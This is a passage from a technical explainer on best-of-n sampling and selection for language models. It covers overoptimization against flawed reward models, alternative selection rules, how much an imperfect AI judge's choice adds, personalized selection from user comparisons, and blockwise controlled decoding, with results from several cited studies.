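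The conclusion changes because win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another. In Huang and colleagues' difficult cases, rare answers have much higher true reward than the rest. Missing them can greatly reduce average reward, but an answer that already beats 99% of the others can gain at most one more percentage point of win rate. If an exceptional answer is worth far more than a good one, average reward is the more relevant goal.

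A large n remains risky even when performance is measured by win rate. Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss includes a term that grows with n times the misordering rate. To stop this growth, they propose a variant of best-of-n that draws n answers and picks one at random from the top n/M by score, rounding n/M up. For n up to M, this is the same as best-of-n. At larger n, no answer is more than M times as likely as under the reference policy.

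Sriraman and Block's paper has no experiments, but the earlier example with a worthless top 1% shows how the variant works. With M = 7, the variant picks from roughly the top seventh.

| n | Average quality of best-of-n | Random pick from the top seventh |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

Sriraman and Block also prove that Huang and colleagues' rule can have a much larger loss in win rate than this variant, even with the best β. But they expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n isn't a concern.

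### What the alternatives cost

Most of these rules still require n answers, and some need a large n to be worthwhile. In the example above, the top-seventh rule raises quality from 0.81 to 0.86 but uses 256 answers instead of 10. Huang and colleagues' theory implies that pessimistic selection needs on the order of 1/ε answers to reach its smaller loss, while best-of-n reaches its own optimum with about ε^(−2/3). For ε = 0.001, that is 1,000 answers versus 100, ignoring constants. Choosing a smaller n for plain best-of-n is the only remedy that reduces computation.

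Scoring can also require more compute. An ensemble of five reward models requires five times as much scoring. Yu and colleagues' penalty requires two more network passes per answer, which can run in parallel and use about as much compute as the original scoring.

Every rule has a setting to choose, except those that take the average or lowest score of an ensemble. Choosing it well usually requires answers of known quality. HedgeTune needs these answers only once, and a stronger reward model or an AI judge that is too expensive for everyday use can rate them. Any mistakes in those ratings carry over to the tuned rule. Some settings need less precise tuning. In Yu and colleagues' tests, accuracy at n = 512 stayed between 79.8% and 81.0% when the penalty had anywhere from 60% to 100% of the weight.

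If the selector is sound, limiting its influence loses real gains. With a perfect selector, picking from the top seventh wins at most about 93% of comparisons with a single draw, while best-of-256 wins 99.6%.

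## How much real value can one choice among k options add?

One choice among k options raises the average value of the result by about ρσm(k). σ is the standard deviation of real value among options for the same prompt, ρ is the correlation between the chooser's judgment and real value among those options, and m(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. With 16 options and a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 0.88σ, about what a perfect chooser gets from three options (0.85σ). The formula fails when values are far from normally distributed, as when success is rare but easy to recognise. Choosing separately for each part of a task can add much more than choosing once among finished answers.

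### The gain formula

As with noisy scores, an imperfect chooser gains ρ times as much as a perfect one if judgment and value both follow bell curves.

| Options | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.28σ | 0.11σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 0.51σ | 0.21σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 0.88σ | 0.35σ |
| 64 | 2.34σ | 1.17σ | 0.47σ |

Judging the options more accurately usually adds more value than having more of them. Choosing among 64 options with ratings that have a correlation of 0.2 with real value adds less than choosing perfectly between two. With four options, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 1 adds as much as keeping it at 0.5 and increasing the number of options to about 31.

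Animal and plant breeders use the same formula, written R = i·r·σ_A, to predict how much selection will improve the next generation. The intensity i is how far above average the selected parents score, in standard deviations. The accuracy r is the correlation between estimated and true breeding values, and σ_A is the standard deviation of true breeding values. If a breeder keeps only the best of k candidates, i equals m(k). Breeders repeat the selection every generation, so modest gains add up.

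### Why log₂k bits is a ceiling on selection

Naming one of k options takes log₂k bits, which is 4 bits for 16 options. No method of choosing among k draws from the reference policy can move the output distribution more than log₂k bits of KL divergence from that policy. An answer can be returned only if at least one draw produces it. If a single draw produces it with probability p, the probability that at least one of k draws does is at most kp. Choosing therefore multiplies any answer's probability by at most k. The KL divergence is the average base-2 logarithm of that factor, so it cannot exceed log₂k bits.

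The actual KL divergence is lower, at most 2.65 bits for best-of-16 and one bit in the two-output example from Beirami and colleagues. A random pick among 16 options also takes 4 bits to name, but it leaves the distribution unchanged.

Like the KL formula, log₂k depends on neither σ nor ρ, so bits don't measure value. Choosing among 16 file names and choosing among 16 medical treatments both take 4 bits, but the stakes are very different. We also need σ to calculate the maximum gain from the number of bits. For values that follow a bell curve, the maximum is σ√(2·KL), which is 2.35σ for 4 bits (2.77 nats).

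### AI judges that agree overall but choose poorly

The ρ in the formula is a correlation across answers to the same prompt. Developers often check an AI judge by pooling answers to many prompts and correlating its scores with reference scores, which can give a much higher correlation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured both. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The reference scores came with the dataset.

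The overall correlation was 0.47, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the judge's top pick recovered 21.0% of the gain a perfect chooser would have made over a random pick. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

The two correlations differ because 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model, and both the judge and the reference scores reflect this. This agreement raises the overall correlation but doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt. The other 19% of the variance was within prompts, so σ is only 0.44 times the overall spread. Using the overall correlation and spread in the formula would overestimate the gain about fourfold.

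Easy comparisons can make a judge look even better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the four similar answers.

If the formula holds, a judge should recover a share of the possible gain equal to its within-prompt correlation, however many options there are. Scores from five judges on the same sample of 500 prompts give a rough test of this.

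| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The formula's prediction is within six percentage points for every judge, but it was less accurate on some other data. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 recovered 87% of the possible gain. Most of those prompts have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so a bell curve describes their values poorly. In a pilot with four answers from a single model, the correlation was 0.29, but the judge recovered only 2% of the gain. The pilot is the closest of these tests to ordinary best-of-n sampling, but its 24 prompts are too few for a reliable estimate.

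Part of GPT-5's problem was that it used only about 20 distinct scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and two thirds of the pairs of answers tied. On 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two answers directly raised the share of the gain it recovered from 21% to 61%. But with four answers per prompt, GPT-4.1-mini recovered only 12% of the gain when it compared every pair, and 26% when it scored each answer separately, which took less than half as many tokens. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes useful in practice at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4.

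Long pieces of work are harder to judge. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the work of AI research agents. The researchers inserted one flaw into an agent's record of its work or its final report. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher than the flawed version. The best success rates were 46% for flaws in reasoning, 55% for flaws in tool use and 48% for flaws in reports. Ties counted as failures, so a rate below 50% doesn't mean a judge was worse than chance. Success rates fell further when judges had to pick the original from among four to seven flawed versions.

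### People choosing for themselves

When people choose something for their own use, their taste largely defines its value. ρ can then be close to 1 for qualities they can see, such as style, but may be much lower for qualities they can't check, such as whether a factual claim is true. They are also limited by how many options they have time to inspect.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 960 online participants. Some asked a question about food, such as what to cook for dinner, and GPT-4o had already written 20 answers to it. Others requested a picture, such as concept art for a video game hero, and an image model had already made 40 versions. Participants saw two options at a time and picked the one they preferred. After each pick, a program updated its estimate of their taste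 and selected the next pair. Finally, participants compared the program's choice for them with the model's default answer.

Half the participants played a character described to them, and the other half followed their own taste. The table shows how often the second group preferred the chosen option to the default.

| Options | Random pick | After fewer comparisons | After more comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
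| 20 texts | 43.8% | 79.2% (5 comparisons) | 85.8% (10 comparisons) |
| 40 images | 42.3% | 79.8% (10 comparisons) | 82.4% (20 comparisons) |

The margins of error are several points, so it is unclear whether the last ten comparisons of images helped. Random picks scored below 50%, which suggests the default was slightly better than a typical option in the pool.

Five comparisons show a person at most 10 of the 20 texts, so the program could recommend a text the person had never seen. But people might do about as well by keeping the winner of each comparison and comparing it with a new option. They would see 6 options in five comparisons and 11 in ten. If values follow a bell curve and people are perfectly consistent, they would prefer the final winner to the default about 81% of the time after five comparisons and 88% after ten, close to the measured 79.2% and 85.8%. The predicted rates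 correspond to gains of 1.27σ and 1.59σ. Pădurean and colleagues did not test this simpler method, but they did test random pairs followed by a choice based on the estimated taste, which scored 73.3% and 76.7% on texts.

A session took about seven and a half minutes, including the final comparisons. Whether that is worthwhile depends on σ. For a perfect chooser, a sixth option adds 0.104σ and a seventh adds 0.085σ, so if the time spent inspecting each option is worth 0.1σ, it is not worth inspecting more than six. If the chooser's judgments have a correlation of 0.5 with the options' real value, each added option is worth half as much, and the limit falls to three.

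### Rare successes and near-identical options

One choice can add far more value than the formula predicts when success is rare but easy to recognise. Suppose 1% of options succeed, the rest are worthless, and the chooser always recognises a success. The chance of choosing a success then equals the coverage, which is the probability that at least one of the k options succeeds, and σ is about a tenth of the value of a success.

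| Options | Chance of success | Actual gain | Gain predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.30σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.39σ | 1.77σ |
| 64 | 47.4% | 4.67σ | 2.34σ |
| 256 | 92.4% | 9.18σ | 2.83σ |

With 4 or 16 options, the formula overestimates the gain, because the list will probably contain no success. With 64 options it predicts half the actual gain, and with 256 it predicts less than a third. A rare success therefore makes a choice especially valuable only when there are enough options to make finding one likely.

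The gain also depends on recognising a successful option. Suppose a checker accepts every success but also 1% of failures, and the chooser takes one accepted option at random. The chance of success with 64 options is then 36%, compared with 47% with a perfect checker, and it levels off at about 50% as the number of options grows. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generated a very large number of programs, then filtered and grouped them by how they behaved when run.

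When the options are nearly alike, even a perfect chooser gains almost nothing. Landesberg gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, where a perfect chooser gains 0.16 over a random pick. Without the first answer, the gain would be only 0.01, and it would hardly matter whether the judge could tell the remaining three apart.

Options that share most of their content cause the same problem. If four reports follow the same outline, a poor outline lowers the value of all four, and choosing among them can't fix it. When the values of any two options have a correlation of 0.9, the spread among them is √0.1, or 0.32, of the overall spread, and the gain from choosing shrinks by the same factor. More varied options can therefore help more than a longer list, if their average quality doesn't drop much. For half of each pool, Pădurean and colleagues had the model first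 list different interests a person might have, then write one option for each.

### One choice against several

Choosing part by part can produce gains that would take an impractical number of whole answers. Suppose an answer's value is the sum of ten independent parts with equal spread. Variances add, so each part has a spread of σ/√10. Picking the best of four candidates for a part gains 1.03σ/√10, and ten such picks gain

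10 × 1.03σ/√10 = √10 × 1.03σ ≈ 3.25σ.

The ten picks use 40 candidate parts, as much text as four whole answers. Choosing among four whole answers gains only 1.03σ, and matching the ten picks would take about 1,000 whole answers. Specifying the ten picks takes 20 bits, while specifying one answer out of 1,000 takes about 10, so the same gain can take different numbers of bits.

Choosing part by part can add more value than choosing among whole answers, even if the chooser judges parts less well. With ten parts and the same number of candidates per choice, it adds more if ρ for a part is more than 1/√10 (about 32%) of ρ for a whole answer.

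The advantage of choosing each part of an answer separately, rather than choosing among whole answers, grows with the length of the answer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that, for a fixed improvement in the average part, the number of whole answers needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. When the chooser picks each part separately, the number of candidates needed per part doesn't depend on the length. Suppose an answer has 100 parts and each is right half the time. If the chooser can recognise a right part, two candidates per part are enough to get 75 parts right on average. Only about one whole answer in 3.5 million has at least 75 parts right.

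The parts of a real answer depend on one another, so the chooser has to predict from an unfinished answer how good the finished one will be. *Time to REFLECT* found that whether judging a part alone helps depends on the flaw. GPT-5.4 detected 56% of flaws in reasoning when it judged only the altered step and 37% when it judged the whole record. But some flaws, such as drifting off topic, were easier to detect in the whole record.

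### Measured results for selecting block by block

Several studies have tested repeated selection by dividing an answer into blocks of equal length. The model writes several candidates for the first block, a scorer picks one, and the model continues from there. If a block is as long as the whole answer, this is ordinary best-of-n.

Choosing block by block works well when the scorer can predict the final score. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) began with answer length as the reward, which made success easy to measure. Choosing among 6 candidates per block produced answers about as long as choosing among 50 whole ones. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) aimed to raise the lowest of several reward scores. With blocks of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), choosing among 4 candidates per block scored higher than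 choosing the best of 16 whole answers of 256 tokens. That comparison used reward scores, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the result.

On helpfulness and summaries, Mudgal and colleagues found that selection by block had a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence, as judged by an AI model. This may be because the scoring was less accurate. The scorer they trained for unfinished text matched human preferences on 63% of held-out pairs of complete answers, compared with 71% for their ordinary reward model. Smaller blocks generally gave worse results at the same KL divergence, although they allow more choices and so would do better if an answer's value were simply the sum of independent parts.

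Selection by block did better than best-of-n in a later comparison. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on four tasks. Best-of-n chose among 30 whole answers, while the block method chose among 30 candidates for each of four blocks, so both generated the same amount of text. GPT-4.1 then compared each method's answers with those of the unmodified model. The table shows the win rates averaged over the eight models.

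| Task | Best of 30 whole answers | Best of 30 for each block | More candidates for early blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies (HH-RLHF) | 70.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| Harmless replies (HarmfulQA) | 79.1% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Positive film reviews | 80.8% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.1% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

With 30 candidates for every block, the block method did better than a single choice in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and task. Four independent blocks would double the gain from a single choice, but converting the average win rates with a bell curve suggests an increase of only about a fifth to a third on the first three tasks. On GSM8K, three of the eight models won less than half of their comparisons with either method, so selection seems to have made their answers worse. Quamar and colleagues suspect that the reward model scored long chains of reasoning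 poorly.

Their measurements on HH-RLHF help explain why the blocks contribute unequally. The variance of the candidates' reward scores fell by 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth and last, where the spread (standard deviation) was less than half that in the first. The first choice could therefore add the most, but it was also the hardest to judge. The score of the unfinished text correlated with the final score at 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three. Giving early blocks more candidates raised average win rates by 1 to 2 points, so on these tasks the larger spread seems to have outweighed the less accurate scores.

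Repeated selection also puts more pressure on a flawed scorer. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence by multiplying the best-of-n formula by the number of blocks. For four successive choices, each among 30 candidates, the bound is 9.7 nats, the same as for one choice among about 46,000 whole answers. A reward model that is safe for one choice among 30 may therefore cause overoptimization when used for four.
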